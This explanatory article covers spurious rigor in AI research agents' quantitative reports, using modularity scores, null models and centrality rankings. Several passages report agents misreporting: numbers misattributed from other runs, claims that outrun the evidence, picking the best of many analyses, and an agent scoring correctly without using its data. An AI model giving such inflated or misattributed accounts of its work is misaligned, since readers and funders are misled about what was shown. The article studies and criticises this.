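# Spurious rigor in quantitative analyses produced by AI research agents

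## What is spurious rigor, and when does a number count as evidence?

Spurious rigor is the use of statistics, scores, or formal categories that add little or no evidence for the claim they accompany. A number may be exact and correctly calculated, yet it would have been much the same if the claim were false. The problem is as old as statistics, but it has become more pressing since AI systems began to run whole studies and write up the results.

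Suppose someone asks an AI research agent to map the research on soil carbon. It returns a network of 400 concepts in colored clusters, with a "modularity" of 0.93. Modularity is the share of links that fall inside clusters minus the share expected by chance, and it cannot exceed 1. The agent also lists twelve "bridge concepts", chosen with a centrality measure (a formula that ranks points by their position in a network), and provides an ontology with seven categories. Even if every figure in this invented example were correct, the results would not yet show that soil carbon research divides into separate schools, that ideas cross between them at the twelve bridges, or that the seven categories are the natural ones for the subject. A reader might still draw those conclusions, and a funder might put money into research on the bridge concepts.

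A graph, or network, consists of nodes (things) and the edges (relations) that join them, such as airports and the flights between them. In a knowledge graph, the nodes are concepts or entities and the edges are stated relations, such as "tillage reduces soil carbon", which software often extracts from text. An ontology is a formal scheme of categories and relations for a subject. For example, it might classify tillage as a kind of land management and include the relation "land management acts on soil".

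The system in the example is an AI research agent, a language model that runs in a loop with tools, plans a study, writes and runs code, and reports the results with little human help. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, describe a loop in which the model writes code to run on the data or calls a tool, uses the output to choose its next step, and repeats this until it writes an answer. The software around the model, its "harness", supplies the files, the code execution and the control flow. Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, ran eight pairings of model and harness on 100 tasks, most of them built from recently published science. Each run included planning, literature retrieval, execution, analysis, writing and the agent's review of its own report. A run averaged 92 steps with no human involved, and someone who reads only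 the final report sees none of those steps.

### How far a number should move belief

The evidential weight of a result is how much it should change belief in a claim. One standard measure is the likelihood ratio: the probability of the result if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Bayes' theorem then gives the update:

$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{P(\text{result} \mid \text{claim true})}{P(\text{result} \mid \text{claim false})}$$

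Suppose that, if the soil carbon literature has real communities, a modularity of 0.93 or more is 95% likely. Whether such a score is strong evidence of real communities depends on how often it would turn up if there were none.

| Chance of the score if communities are real | Chance if they are not | Likelihood ratio | Belief after, starting from 50% | Belief after, starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
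| 95% | 90% | 1.06 | 51% | 21% |
| 95% | 50% | 1.9 | 66% | 32% |
| 95% | 5% | 19 | 95% | 83% |

The top and bottom rows have the same score and arithmetic, but the reader learns almost nothing from the top row and a great deal from the bottom one.

Extra decimal places don't make a score stronger evidence. The exact value 0.9312 is improbable whatever the literature looks like, and only the likelihood ratio matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Likelihood Ratios, Likelihoodism, and the Law of Likelihood* states that the absolute size of a likelihood is irrelevant to the strength of the evidence. Adding more statistics helps less than one might expect. Ten independent scores like the one in the top row would together raise a belief from 50% to 63%, and it would take about 55 to match a single score like the one in the bottom row. Ten statistics from one graph are not independent,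 so the real gain is usually smaller.

Not all statisticians accept the ratio as the measure of evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the classical school of Fisher, Neyman and Pearson rejects it. Even its strictest defenders, the likelihoodists, apply it only where each hypothesis fixes exact probabilities for the data. The hypothesis "soil carbon research has schools of thought" fixes no probability for a modularity of 0.93, so the 95% in the table is a guess. This is less of a problem for spotting empty numbers, because a probability cannot exceed 1. If graphs without communities reach the score 90% of the time, the ratio is at most 1/0.9, or 1.11, which can raise a 50% probability to no more than 53%.

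The philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo (2018) reaches the same verdict from a rival account of evidence. She holds that data support a claim only if the method had a real chance of exposing the claim's flaws. If a method is "practically guaranteed" to agree with the claim, she calls the result "bad evidence, no test". Her example is a set of clinical trials at Duke University (2007–10), which enrolled more than 100 patients to receive chemotherapy that a prediction model matched to their tumors. A student had warned that the developers removed over half of the original samples and kept only those that fitted the model best. When outside statisticians kept the training and test data properly separate, the model predicted no better than chance.

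The two accounts treat searching differently. Mayo (2025) objects that tests built on the ratio can report strong evidence for a claim even though little has been done to rule out its flaws, in part because the tests don't account for how the result was selected. An obvious example is an agent that runs twenty analyses and reports the best one. The objection is sound when the ratio is computed as if the best analysis had been the only one, but much weaker when the result being tested is "the best of twenty came out positive". With a 5% false-alarm rate and twenty independent tries on pure noise, at least one comes out positive 64% of the time, so the ratio cannot exceed about 1.6. But readers can make that correction only if they know about the other nineteen analyses.

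### Where the second probability comes from

Whether a score counts as evidence depends on how likely it would be if the claim were false, but reports rarely give that probability. Estimating it requires a null model, a description of what the data would look like if the claimed pattern were absent. Mobini, Holst and colleagues built one to compare the real reference lists of 10,000 papers with lists that GPT-4o wrote for the same papers. Their random baseline kept the number of references and the mix of fields but removed any other structure. If a graph statistic is about the same for the real lists and the random ones, it reflects only list lengths and fields. A difference from a null model that ignored list lengths would be easy to find but would mean little, because it could come from the lengths alone.

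A null model can show that a result is a construction artifact, meaning that the way someone built the data or the graph had already fixed the result. Researchers long mapped the Internet with traceroute, a tool that records the route from one computer to another, and inferred from the maps that the network follows a power law, in which a few nodes have very many connections and most have few. Clauset and Moore's *Traceroute sampling makes random graphs appear to have power law degree distributions* shows that sampling from a single source in this way produces an apparent power law even in a random graph, where nodes differ only modestly in their number of edges. The procedure follows roughly shortest paths outward, so it catches most edges near the source and misses most of those further away. *On the Bias of Traceroute Sampling*, by Achlioptas, Kempe and Clauset, proves that this happens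 even when every node has exactly the same number of edges. The Internet may still follow a power law, but seeing one in a traceroute map is weak evidence for it.

A number can also beat its null model but lack construct validity, meaning that it doesn't measure what it is named after. Tests of AI agents in biology often give the agent a dataset and a question and count correct answers, assuming that those answers came from the data. Zhang and Li checked this assumption on 18 questions about single-cell data. Agents running Anthropic's Claude models answered 95% correctly with the data and 83% correctly without any. In one run, the researchers had deleted the gene that was the correct answer. The agent noted that the gene was missing, still chose it because it was "the only option left", and got full marks. When the researchers credited only correct answers that also responded to both the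 removal and the reversal of the evidence, the score fell from 95% to 41%.

With the first two figures, the formula gives a correct answer a likelihood ratio of about 1.14 for the claim that the agent used the data. This assumes that an agent that ignores its data would get the no-data score. A correct answer would then raise the probability of that claim from 50% to 53%.

### Invented, misattributed and empty numbers

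A number in an agent's report can fail as evidence for a claim in three ways. The agent may have invented it rather than computed it. It may be misattributed, meaning it is a real output from a different experiment, metric or run. Or it may be empty, meaning it is correct and properly labeled but no more likely if the claim is true than if it is false.

Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, separated invented numbers from misattributed ones by hand-labeling 256 numerical claims in 18 agent-written papers. Roughly four in five of the unsupported numbers existed in the agent's files but belonged to something else. Searching the files for a number will expose an invented one, but the same search accepted 87–95% of the misattributed ones, so a checker has to establish which run the number came from. The group built a program that does this for some claims. Of the 85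 claims it certified, human annotators judged 78 traceable to the right source. Alfaqeeh and colleagues state that certification does not show that the underlying experiment is sound.

Empty numbers pass all of these checks. A reviewer who reruns the soil carbon code will get 0.93 again, from the right graph and by the right formula. The rerun tests whether the result follows from the data, but the result's weight as evidence depends on what other data would have given, which a rerun doesn't test. Empty numbers are therefore the core of the subject, and they may also be the most persistent of the three faults. Fei and colleagues found that invented evidence was much rarer in the strongest systems they tested, while claims that went beyond the work supporting them appeared at nearly the same rate in all eight.

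Some of the confusion comes from the word "rigor". *Rigor in AI* (Olteanu, Blodgett and colleagues, 2025) observes that AI researchers mostly take it to mean the correct application of mathematical, statistical or computational methods, and argues that this is one facet of six. Two of the others, conceptual rigor (whether the thing under study is clearly defined) and interpretative rigor (whether the findings support the inference), bear directly on empty numbers. The soil carbon report could be methodologically perfect and lack both. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (Nguyen) defines rigor more briefly as the disciplined use of methods and standards that support a field's aims. By that definition, a well-computed statistic with no bearing on the question isn't rigorous.

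### The fault before AI

The best-known description of the fault is in Richard Feynman's *Cargo Cult Science* (1974). South Sea islanders had seen military planes land with goods during the war. To make the planes return, they built runways, lit fires along them and sat a man in a hut with wooden headphones. "The form is perfect", Feynman said, but no airplanes land. He thought much educational and psychological research had the same defect. His remedy, close in spirit to the likelihood ratio, was for researchers to report whatever else could explain their result and to make sure a theory fits something beyond the facts that suggested it.

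Feynman's model of good practice was a 1937 experiment by Young, who wanted to train rats to go to the third door from wherever they started. The rats kept going to the door where the food had last been. Young repainted the doors, masked the smell of food and covered the corridor, but the rats still found that door. They were using the sound of the floor, and the cue disappeared only when he set the corridor in sand. Any maze score recorded before he added the sand might have measured the rats' hearing. According to Feynman, later experimenters never cited Young and went on running rats as before.

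The economist Paul Romer (2015), in *Mathiness in the Theory of Economic Growth*, described a form of spurious rigor found in equations. "Mathiness" mixes words and symbols as mathematical theory does but leaves the links between them loose. One of his examples is a growth model with an input called "location", which has no unit of measurement and refers to nothing a person could observe. The model's designers nevertheless assert that a country's supply of location is proportional to its population. Romer asked whether a 70-year-old retiree adds as much of it as a five-year-old. He had built models that rival the ones he criticized, and he blamed academic factions for mathiness, so his choice of targets calls for some caution. Spurious rigor can arise without a factional motive, however.

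His economic argument carries over better. Readers cannot easily tell mathiness from real theory. He predicted, by analogy with the market for used cars, that once mathiness had wasted readers' time often enough, they would stop checking anything with symbols in it, authors would stop doing the hard work of real theory, and only mathiness would remain, "worth little, but cheap to produce". His evidence was anecdotal. For instance, he pointed to a published proof that needed a fraction to be below 1 when a formula on the same page made it greater than 1, an error that neither colleagues nor reviewers had caught.

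*Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* (Fa and Culjak, 2026) argues that human time and expertise used to limit how many plausible analyses anyone could produce, and that agents push the time and expertise needed for each additional one toward zero. This does less harm in software, because each new version of a program has to run and pass its tests. Another analysis of the same health survey faces no such test, and usually adds another plausible explanation without ruling any out.

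The volume of papers was rising before agents could run a study alone. University of Surrey researchers counted papers that used one US health survey to link conditions, lifestyle and clinical outcomes, and found an average of four a year from 2014 to 2021 and 190 in 2024 (Times Higher Education, *Flood of AI-assisted research ‘weakening quality of science’*, 2025). They connected the surge with AI tools and judged many of the papers superficial, though the count does not show how many of them AI helped to write. Fa and Culjak point out that an agent that can produce an analysis for almost nothing can also try to refute it for almost nothing, and they want journals to expect such an attempt with every claim based on existing data.

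## What does a high modularity score show?

The 0.93 in the soil carbon example comes from a formula that Mark Newman and Michelle Girvan introduced in 2004. It scores a partition, which is a division of the nodes into groups with every node in exactly one:

$$Q = \sum_{c}\left[\frac{L_c}{m} - \left(\frac{d_c}{2m}\right)^2\right]$$

Here *m* is the number of edges in the graph, and *L_c* is the number of edges with both ends in group *c*. A node's degree is its number of edges, and *d_c* is the sum of the degrees of the nodes in group *c*. The first term is the share of all edges that lie inside the group. The second is roughly the share that would lie there if every edge were cut in half and the halves were rejoined at random. A half-edge belongs to group *c* with probability *d_c*/2*m*, and the second term squares this probability because both halves of an edge must belong to the group.

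Take two triangles joined by one edge, which makes seven edges in all. Each triangle has three edges inside it, and its nodes have degrees 2, 2 and 3, which add up to 7. With each triangle as a group,

$$Q = 2\left[\frac{3}{7} - \left(\frac{7}{14}\right)^2\right] = 0.857 - 0.5 = 0.357$$

Putting all six nodes in one group gives a modularity of 0. Moving one of the two nodes on the joining edge into the other triangle's group gives 0.122. In this case, the obvious division, with each triangle as its own group, scores highest.

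The number of groups limits the score. A partition into *k* groups cannot score above 1 − 1/*k*, as McDiarmid and Skerman (2025) note in *Modularity and random graphs*, so a score of 0.93 needs at least 15 groups. Fifteen disconnected pieces with equal numbers of edges score 0.933 regardless of their internal structure. Fortunato and Barthélemy (2007), in *Resolution limit in community detection*, point out that the pieces can be cliques, in which every node is joined to every other, or trees, which have no loops. They also show that a connected graph with *m* edges can score at most about 1 − 2/√*m*, so a connected graph needs roughly 800 edges to reach 0.93. If the soil carbon map has 400 concepts and only 500 edges, it must be in fragments to score that high, and the score may largely reflect the number of fragments.

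### Why graphs without communities score high

Reports usually give the highest Q that an algorithm could find. The number of possible partitions grows from 203 for six nodes to about 52 trillion for twenty, so trying them all quickly becomes impractical. Finding the maximum is also NP-hard, as McDiarmid and Skerman (2018) recount in *Modularity of Erdős-Rényi random graphs*, so no known method is fast on every graph. The popular Louvain algorithm starts with each node in its own group, then moves each node in turn into whichever neighbor's group raises Q the most. When no move helps, it treats each group as a single node, adds up the edges between groups, and repeats the process until Q no longer rises. The result is usually a high-scoring partition but not necessarily the best one.

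Searching for the partition with the highest modularity (Q) produces high scores even in random networks, which have no real communities. Random edges fall unevenly, and among trillions of partitions some happen to fit the unevenness. *Modularity from Fluctuations in Random Graphs and Complex Networks* (Guimerà, Sales-Pardo and Amaral, 2004) gives the example of 200 nodes in which each pair has a 2% chance of an edge, for about 400 edges in total. If the nodes are divided at random into seven equal groups, each group contains about 8 edges and Q is about zero. A search typically finds seven groups with about 36 edges inside each, which gives a Q of 0.49 by the paper's formula.

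A common rule of thumb, repeated in Fortunato and Barthélemy's paper, treats a modularity score (Q) above 0.3 or 0.4 as a clear sign of real groups. The random graph easily exceeds this threshold. The same paper warns that a modularity score means nothing unless it is compared with the score of a random graph of the same size.

Reichardt and Bornholdt (2006), in *When are networks truly modular?*, used results from the physics of disordered magnets to estimate the value for a random graph. For *N* nodes and a probability *p* of an edge between any two, the expected maximum is

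$$Q \approx 0.97\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{pN}}$$

In a sparse graph this estimate is close to 0.97/√*c*, where *c* is the average degree. McDiarmid and Skerman later proved that the maximum shrinks as 1/√*c*, ruling out a different rate that Guimerà and colleagues had proposed. For large random graphs with *c* above 1, the maximum almost certainly lies between 0.668/√*c* and 3.06/√*c*. The upper limit is loose (it exceeds 1 until *c* is above 9), so the table gives only the estimate and the lower limit.

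| Average degree of a large random graph | Estimated maximum Q | Proven lower limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or less | close to 1 (proved) | close to 1 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.47 |
| 4 | 0.49 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 0.31 | 0.21 |
| 50 | 0.14 | 0.09 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.07 |

In the top row, the graph has so few edges that it falls into many small pieces, each of which becomes a group. *Partitioning and modularity of graphs with arbitrary degree distribution* gives a lower estimate when degrees vary, because it replaces 1/√*c* with the average of √*k* divided by the average of *k*, where *k* is a node's degree.

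Some highly regular graphs score even higher. In a ring of 400 nodes, each joined only to its two neighbors, every node is in the same position as every other, so no set of nodes forms a natural community. Cutting the ring into 20 arcs of 20 nodes leaves 95% of the edges inside groups, compared with 5% expected by chance, which gives a Q of 0.90. A ring of 1,000 nodes reaches about 0.94.

Large trees can also score close to 1. McDiarmid and Skerman list a lower bound of 1 − 2√(2Δ/*n*) on the maximum modularity of a tree with *n* nodes and a largest degree of Δ. For a tree with 10,000 nodes and no node of degree above ten, the maximum is at least 0.91. Treelike graphs, which have few or only local loops, also approach 1 as they grow, provided no node has a large share of the edges. A star, in which one hub is joined to every other node, is a tree, but its maximum is 0. A high score in a sparse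 graph may therefore mean only that the graph has few loops and no dominant hub.

### The wrong groups

Even when a graph has real groups, the partition with the highest Q may not be the one that shows them. Fortunato and Barthélemy demonstrated this with a ring of 30 cliques of five nodes each, in which a single edge joins each clique to the next. The graph has 330 edges: ten inside each clique and 30 between cliques. Each clique's degrees add up to 22. With every clique as its own group,

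$$Q = 30\left[\frac{10}{330} - \left(\frac{22}{660}\right)^2\right] = 0.876$$

If neighboring cliques are merged in pairs, each of the 15 groups has 21 edges inside it and a total degree of 44:

$$Q = 15\left[\frac{21}{330} - \left(\frac{44}{660}\right)^2\right] = 0.888$$

The worse description has the higher score. Good, de Montjoye and Clauset (2009), in *The performance of modularity maximization in practical contexts*, trace this to the random graph in the formula. Merging two groups raises Q whenever there are more edges between them than expected at random. For two neighboring cliques, the expected number is 22 × 22/660, or 0.73, so merging them raises Q even if only one edge joins them. The expected number falls as the ring grows, and with more than 22 cliques, merging neighbors in pairs always raises Q.

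This is called the resolution limit. In the simplest case, two equal groups share one edge, and each has one more edge to the rest of the graph. The partition with the highest modularity merges them if each has fewer than √(*m*/2) edges inside. In a graph of *m* = 100,000 edges, the threshold is about 224, so this partition would merge two cliques of 21 nodes, which have 210 edges each.

The usual remedy is a resolution parameter, which multiplies the second term of the formula. Raising it produces smaller groups, and any value slightly above 1.36 separates the 30 cliques. But Lancichinetti and Fortunato (2011), in *Limits of modularity maximization in community detection*, show that a value high enough to separate small groups can also break up large ones. They generated graphs of 10,000 nodes with known, well-separated groups of 10 to 1,000 nodes and tried a range of settings. Every setting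 wrongly merged or split at least 10% of the nodes, and often many more. Infomap, an algorithm that doesn't use modularity, found the correct groups. A score that Traag and colleagues (2011) had proposed in *Narrow scope for resolution-limit-free community detection* had the same problem as modularity. Tuning does work when the groups are similar in size. In graphs whose groups differed in size by less than a factor of ten, the best settings did better than Infomap.

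Plain modularity can also produce too many groups. Kehagias and Pitsoulis (2012) prove this in *Bad Communities with High Modularity*, using graphs made of separate chains of nodes. For a graph with one chain of three nodes and another of 101, Q is 0.04 when each chain is a group. Splitting the long chain into ten groups raises Q to 0.82, although nothing in the chain marks where to split it.

Very different partitions can also have almost the same score, a problem Good and colleagues call degeneracy. If a graph has *k* sparsely connected groups of equal total degree, merging two of them lowers Q by at most 2/*k*², or 0.005 for 20 groups. The number of ways to combine groups grows at least as fast as 2^(*k*−1), and a great many of the combinations, though not all, score well. The ring of 30 cliques has 1,860,498 partitions of single cliques and neighboring pairs, all scoring between 0.876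 and 0.888.

In real data the disagreement can extend to the largest groups. Good and colleagues sampled high-scoring partitions of the 482-node metabolic network of *Treponema pallidum*, the bacterium that causes syphilis. They kept the nine largest groups in each partition and merged the rest. This reduced the average distance between partitions by only 0.05%, so the differences were not mainly in the small groups. A single run of Louvain on the soil carbon map would give one such partition, and another run might produce different main "schools" at nearly the same Q.

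The score is much more stable than the groups. McDiarmid and Skerman prove that removing one edge changes the maximum score by less than 2/*m*, though the same edge can determine whether two cliques appear as one group or two. An agent that reports 0.93 on every run has therefore shown that the score is stable but has given little evidence about the groups.

### Why scores from different graphs are not comparable

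If an agent reports that soil carbon research, at 0.93, is more divided than forest ecology, at 0.85, the difference may come from the size of the two graphs. A ring of five cliques, each with five nodes and treated as its own group, scores 0.71. A ring of twenty such cliques scores 0.86, although the cliques are equally distinct in both. Good and colleagues show that the maximum modularity score tends to rise with the number of nodes and groups, and that it approaches 1 as many networks grow. They cite scores of at least 0.979 for a web graph with 39 million nodes and 0.984 for one with 118 million, and caution that such values may not mean the web is especially modular. They advise against comparing exact modularity scores across networks.

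The modularity expected by chance falls as a graph gets denser. A score of 0.45 would be unremarkable in a graph with an average degree of 4 but far above chance in one with an average degree of 100. Subtracting the chance value from each score is better than comparing raw scores, but it doesn't remove the effect of the number of groups.

### What modularity is good for, and how to test it

Maximizing modularity can find real groups in favorable conditions. McDiarmid and Skerman consider random graphs built with equally sized groups, where edges are more likely within groups than between them. They report that as the graph and its average degree grow, the share of nodes misplaced by the highest-Q partition approaches zero. This guarantee can fail when some groups are much denser than others. In one example with three groups, the true partition scores about 0.30, but merging two of the groups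 raises the score to 0.34.

Some uses don't require the groups to be real. Peixoto (2021) distinguishes descriptive methods, which divide a network by a chosen criterion, from inferential ones, which estimate how the network was formed and separate structure from chance. His test is whether a conclusion would still be useful if the network turned out to be completely random. Dividing 400 concepts among the pages of an atlas, with few links between pages, passes this test, and a high Q is what the task requires. The claim that soil carbon research has separate schools fails it, because modularity maximization also finds groups in random networks, including 13 in Peixoto's illustration. He argues that descriptive methods generally should not be used for such claims.

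The most common check compares Q with the scores of randomized graphs. The analyst rewires the graph many times while keeping each node's degree, maximizes Q each time, and computes a z-score:

$$z = \frac{Q - \text{mean } Q \text{ of the randomized graphs}}{\text{standard deviation of those } Q}$$

The graph's score must be compared with the maximum score for each randomized graph. Random partitions of the original graph have an expected score below zero, so almost any search result beats them, and McDiarmid and Skerman warn that comparing against them is likely to give a false positive. The analyst also has to use the same algorithm with the same effort on the original and randomized graphs because, as Reichardt and Bornholdt note, the result depends on the algorithm.

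Even a properly computed z-score can mislead if the randomized graphs' scores don't follow a bell curve. For example, two triangles joined by an edge have a z-score of 2.4. On a bell curve, a result that high would occur about once in 120 tries. Here it occurs once in nine, because there are 54 ways to draw seven edges that give the six nodes the same degrees, and six of them produce two joined triangles. It is safer to report how often the randomized graphs match the score.

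False positives also arise when a graph differs from a random one in some way other than having groups. A uniform grid of 100 by 100 nodes that wraps around at the edges, so that every node has four neighbors, scores 0.91 by a formula of Guimerà and colleagues, against an estimate of 0.49 for a random graph of that density. Changing one edge among 20,000 barely affects the maximum modularity, so the random scores lie close together and z is very large. The grid is not random, but it has no communities. The z-score can also miss a small but real group. Adding a ten-node clique to a graph of 20,000 edges changes the maximum by less than 0.005, which may be too little to stand out.

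Analysts can address degeneracy by checking stability: they run the algorithm many times from different starting points and report which nodes stay together. *Scalable detection of statistically significant communities and hierarchies, using message-passing for modularity* (2014) presents a method that looks for statistically significant groups and then subdivides them. On a ring of 24 five-node cliques, the method merged several cliques at the first level, separated them correctly at the second, and did not divide them further.

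Stochastic block models come closest to testing whether a network has groups. In these models, each node belongs to a group, and the chance of an edge between two nodes depends only on their groups. One way to fit such a model is to minimize the description length, the number of bits needed to record the groups and then the edges. Knowing the groups reduces the bits needed to record the edges, because it indicates where most of them lie, but recording each node's group also takes bits. If the group labels take more bits than they save, the simplest explanation is that there are no groups.

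A simplified version of this calculation gives the following results for the graphs above. Each label takes log₂*k* bits for *k* groups, and the number of bits for the edges is the logarithm of the number of ways to place them. The calculation omits the few bits needed to state the totals.

| Graph and partition | Q | Bits without groups | Bits with groups (edges + labels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random graph of 200 nodes, seven groups | 0.49 | 2,820 | 2,433 + 561 = 2,994 |
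| Plain ring of 400 nodes, twenty arcs | 0.90 | 3,626 | 2,040 + 1,729 = 3,769 |
| Ring of 30 cliques, merged in pairs | 0.888 | 2,140 | 828 + 586 = 1,414 |
| Ring of 30 cliques, each its own group | 0.876 | 2,140 | 294 + 736 = 1,030 |

The plain ring has the highest Q in the table, but its groups don't shorten the graph's description enough to offset the information needed to label them. The separate cliques shorten the description the most, although their Q is lower than that of the plain ring or the merged pairs. Block models have limits too. Good and colleagues note that some likelihood-based methods also have a resolution limit and probably many near-equal solutions. A block model can also find groups in a graph that arose by a quite different process, because fitting it only compares explanations that its form allows.

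The last check compares the clusters with information from outside the graph. If the soil carbon clusters are schools of thought, they should line up with something that wasn't used to build the map, such as who trained with whom or which laboratory methods people use. A mismatch is harder to interpret than a match. As Peel, Larremore and Clauset (2016) explain in *The ground truth about metadata and community detection in networks*, researchers know the true groups in an artificial network because they planted them, but the labels attached to nodes in a real network may describe something other than what shaped the links. Fortunato and Hric (2016), in *Community detection in networks*, call community detection an ill-defined problem, with no universal protocol for defining a community or validating an algorithm.

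### What an author must report

A report that uses Q as evidence of communities has to give the graph's number of nodes and edges, average degree, and number of disconnected pieces. It should name the algorithm, the resolution setting and the number of runs, and say how closely the partitions agreed across runs, especially on the largest groups. It also needs to give the maximum scores the same algorithm reaches on randomized graphs, and say what the randomization preserved. If a language model built the graph, rewiring the finished edges doesn't test how the building process affected the score.

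The randomized scores give the probability missing from the soil carbon report. If nearly all the randomized maps also reach 0.93, the score is not evidence against the random model. If none do, it is good evidence against that model, but a grid, which has no communities, would pass the same test. A claim of communities also needs a block model or similar method whose results support several groups over one. A claim that the communities are schools of thought needs the outside information too.

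## What does a centrality ranking show?

The soil carbon report also listed twelve "bridge concepts". Any graph with more than twelve nodes, even a random one, has a top twelve, so the existence of such a list is not evidence for or against any claim about the subject. The only possible evidence is which concepts ranked highest, and that depends on the ranking formula and on whether the edges are right.

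In *Centrality in Social Networks*, Freeman (1979) reviewed the measures then in use and reduced them to three ideas: degree, closeness and betweenness. The founders of Google later developed PageRank to rank web pages. Each formula makes most sense if something moves through the network in a particular way.

| Measure | A node's score | How things would have to move |
|---|---|---|
| Degree | Its number of edges | One step, to all neighbors at once |
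| Closeness | 1 divided by the sum of its distances to all other nodes, where a distance is the number of edges on the shortest route | From each node to every other, by the shortest route |
| Betweenness | For each pair of other nodes, the share of their shortest routes that pass through the node, added up over all pairs | Between all pairs in equal amounts, by the shortest routes |
| PageRank | A small fixed amount, plus (usually) 0.85 times the sum of each neighbor's score divided by that neighbor's number of edges | At random along the edges, with an occasional jump to any node |

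In some networks, each edge also has a weight that measures how strong the relation is. The weighted counterpart of degree is a node's strength, the sum of the weights on its edges.

### Where nothing travels

*Centrality and network flow* (Borgatti, 2005) classifies flows by the routes they take and the way they spread. Traffic may keep to the shortest routes, take longer ones without repeating a node or an edge, or move without restriction. It may pass from node to node like a parcel, or be copied, either to one neighbor at a time or to all at once. Borgatti showed that the standard centrality formulas are fully valid only for the flows they were designed for and give the "wrong" answer for others. He also noted that the most common measures don't suit most of the flows researchers care about.

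*What do centrality measures measure in psychological networks?* (Bringmann, Elmer and colleagues, 2019) gives examples of how centrality measures can fit or fail to fit the way something moves through a network. A mail carrier taking the most efficient route fits betweenness and closeness. A virus such as HIV, which passes to one person at a time while earlier carriers stay infected, fits none of Freeman's three measures.

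It is hard to name anything that travels through a knowledge graph. Suppose the soil carbon map links tillage to soil carbon, soil carbon to infrared spectroscopy (one way to measure it), and spectroscopy to grain protein, which laboratories can measure the same way. The shortest route from tillage to grain protein then runs through spectroscopy and raises spectroscopy's betweenness, but tillage doesn't affect grain protein through spectroscopy. An author could propose a process, such as scientists discovering new topics by following these links, but the shortest route would still be a poor guide. Newman points out in *A measure of betweenness centrality* that in most networks information doesn't flow only along shortest routes, and proposes counting how often a random walk passes through a node.

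Betweenness can mislead even where traffic takes the shortest route. If two bridges cross a river side by side and one is a minute quicker, every shortest route across uses the quicker one, yet closing it would delay each driver by only a minute. In *Betweenness Centrality is not a Network Resilience Metric*, Bhagat-Conway (2026) uses three stylized networks to argue against using betweenness to measure resilience.

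### What one wrong edge can do

In a line of five nodes, A–B–C–D–E, four pairs (A and D, A and E, B and D, B and E) can reach each other only through C, so C has a betweenness of 4, the highest in the graph. Adding a single edge from B to D gives all four pairs a shorter path that avoids C, and C's betweenness falls to 0, the same as A and E.

| Nodes | Degree | Sum of distances | Betweenness | PageRank |
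|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and E | 1 → 1 | 10 → 8 | 0 → 0 | 0.13 → 0.11 |
| B and D | 2 → 3 | 7 → 5 | 3 → 3 | 0.25 → 0.29 |
| C | 2 → 2 | 6 → 6 | 4 → 0 | 0.24 → 0.19 |

C has the same neighbors and distances as before, but it drops from first to third on closeness because B and D are now nearer to the other nodes. Its score on Newman's random-walk measure falls less sharply, from 4 to 1.33, because a third of the traffic between the four pairs would still pass through it.

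Software that extracts edges from papers may misread a sentence and add a false B–D edge, which hides a real bridge. It may also overlook a sentence and leave out a real B–D edge, which makes an ordinary concept look like the most important bridge on the map.

Rankings in larger graphs can be just as fragile. Suppose a graph has two groups of 20 concepts, with every pair inside a group linked, and a concept C linked to one member of each group. The shortest paths for all 400 pairs that span the groups pass through C, which gives it a betweenness of 400, again the highest in the graph. One false edge between two ordinary members, fewer than 0.3% of the resulting 383 edges, cuts C's score to 19 and puts those two members at the top with 361 each. If the extractor wrongly links one unrelated pair in 1,000, about a third of its maps will have at least one false edge between the groups, and if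 it wrongly links one in 200, 87% will.

Degree is less sensitive to wrong edges, because each one changes the count for only two nodes, and by only one. If an extractor has a 20% chance of missing each true edge, a concept with 20 true edges will still have a higher measured degree than one with 16 about seven times in eight.

Simulations have found that random errors in network data affect centrality measures in predictable ways. Borgatti, Carley and Krackhardt (2006), in *On the robustness of centrality measures under conditions of imperfect data*, added or deleted edges or nodes in random networks of various sizes and densities. Accuracy declined smoothly and predictably as errors increased, so they suggested that analysts could put confidence intervals around centrality scores. Platig, Ott and Girvan (2013), in *Robustness of Network Measures to Link Errors*, modeled random false and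 missing links, and their theory closely matched their simulations for degree and betweenness.

But an average over random networks is weak evidence about one particular bridge, and extraction errors are rarely random. A program that treats "SOC" and "soil organic carbon" as two concepts will split the same node in paper after paper. Lucchese tested more realistic faults like this, including misspelled names and spurious companies, in a thesis on networks of firms that share board members. Across six networks and 15 kinds of fault, the faulty networks mostly stayed similar to the originals, but degree was far more resistant to error than betweenness or harmonic centrality, a relative of closeness. Analysts usually have only the faulty graph, and Martin and Niemeyer (2019), in *Influence of measurement errors on networks*, study how to estimate from it how robust its ranking is.

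### Psychology's symptom networks

Clinical psychologists hoped to use centrality to choose treatments. In the network view of mental disorder, depression arises because symptoms cause one another, not because a hidden condition produces them. For example, poor sleep leads to tiredness, and tiredness to sadness. Researchers draw the symptoms as nodes and usually use partial correlations as edges, meaning the correlation between two symptoms when all the others are held constant. The most central symptom then looks like the best one to treat. *Childhood Trauma, Cognition, and Eating Psychopathology* states the underlying assumption that deactivating highly central nodes would affect the others and collapse the network.

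Epskamp, Borsboom and Fried (2017), in *Estimating psychological networks and their accuracy*, showed how easily a centrality ranking can appear among equally central variables. They simulated data for 500 people from a network of eight variables, each with two equally strong links, so that all eight had the same strength, closeness and betweenness. The estimated network closely resembled the true one, but its centralities differed between variables. A researcher who didn't know the true network could have wrongly picked out one variable as the most important.

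Epskamp and colleagues proposed a correlation stability coefficient to catch such cases. The analyst drops a share of the people at random, re-estimates the network, correlates the new centralities with the original ones, and repeats this many times for different shares. The coefficient is the largest share that can be dropped while the correlation stays at 0.7 or higher with 95% probability. Epskamp and colleagues recommended a value of at least 0.25 and preferably above 0.5, though they called these cutoffs "somewhat arbitrary". In the network of equal variables, the coefficient was 0.08 for strength and 0.05 for closeness and betweenness. In real data on 17 symptoms in 359 women with full or partial post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), it was 0.44 for strength but again 0.05 for closeness and betweenness. Upsetting thoughts had the highest strength in that network, and being jumpy had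 the highest closeness. The 95% interval for the difference in strength between these two symptoms ran from −0.20 to 0.35, so either could have the higher strength.

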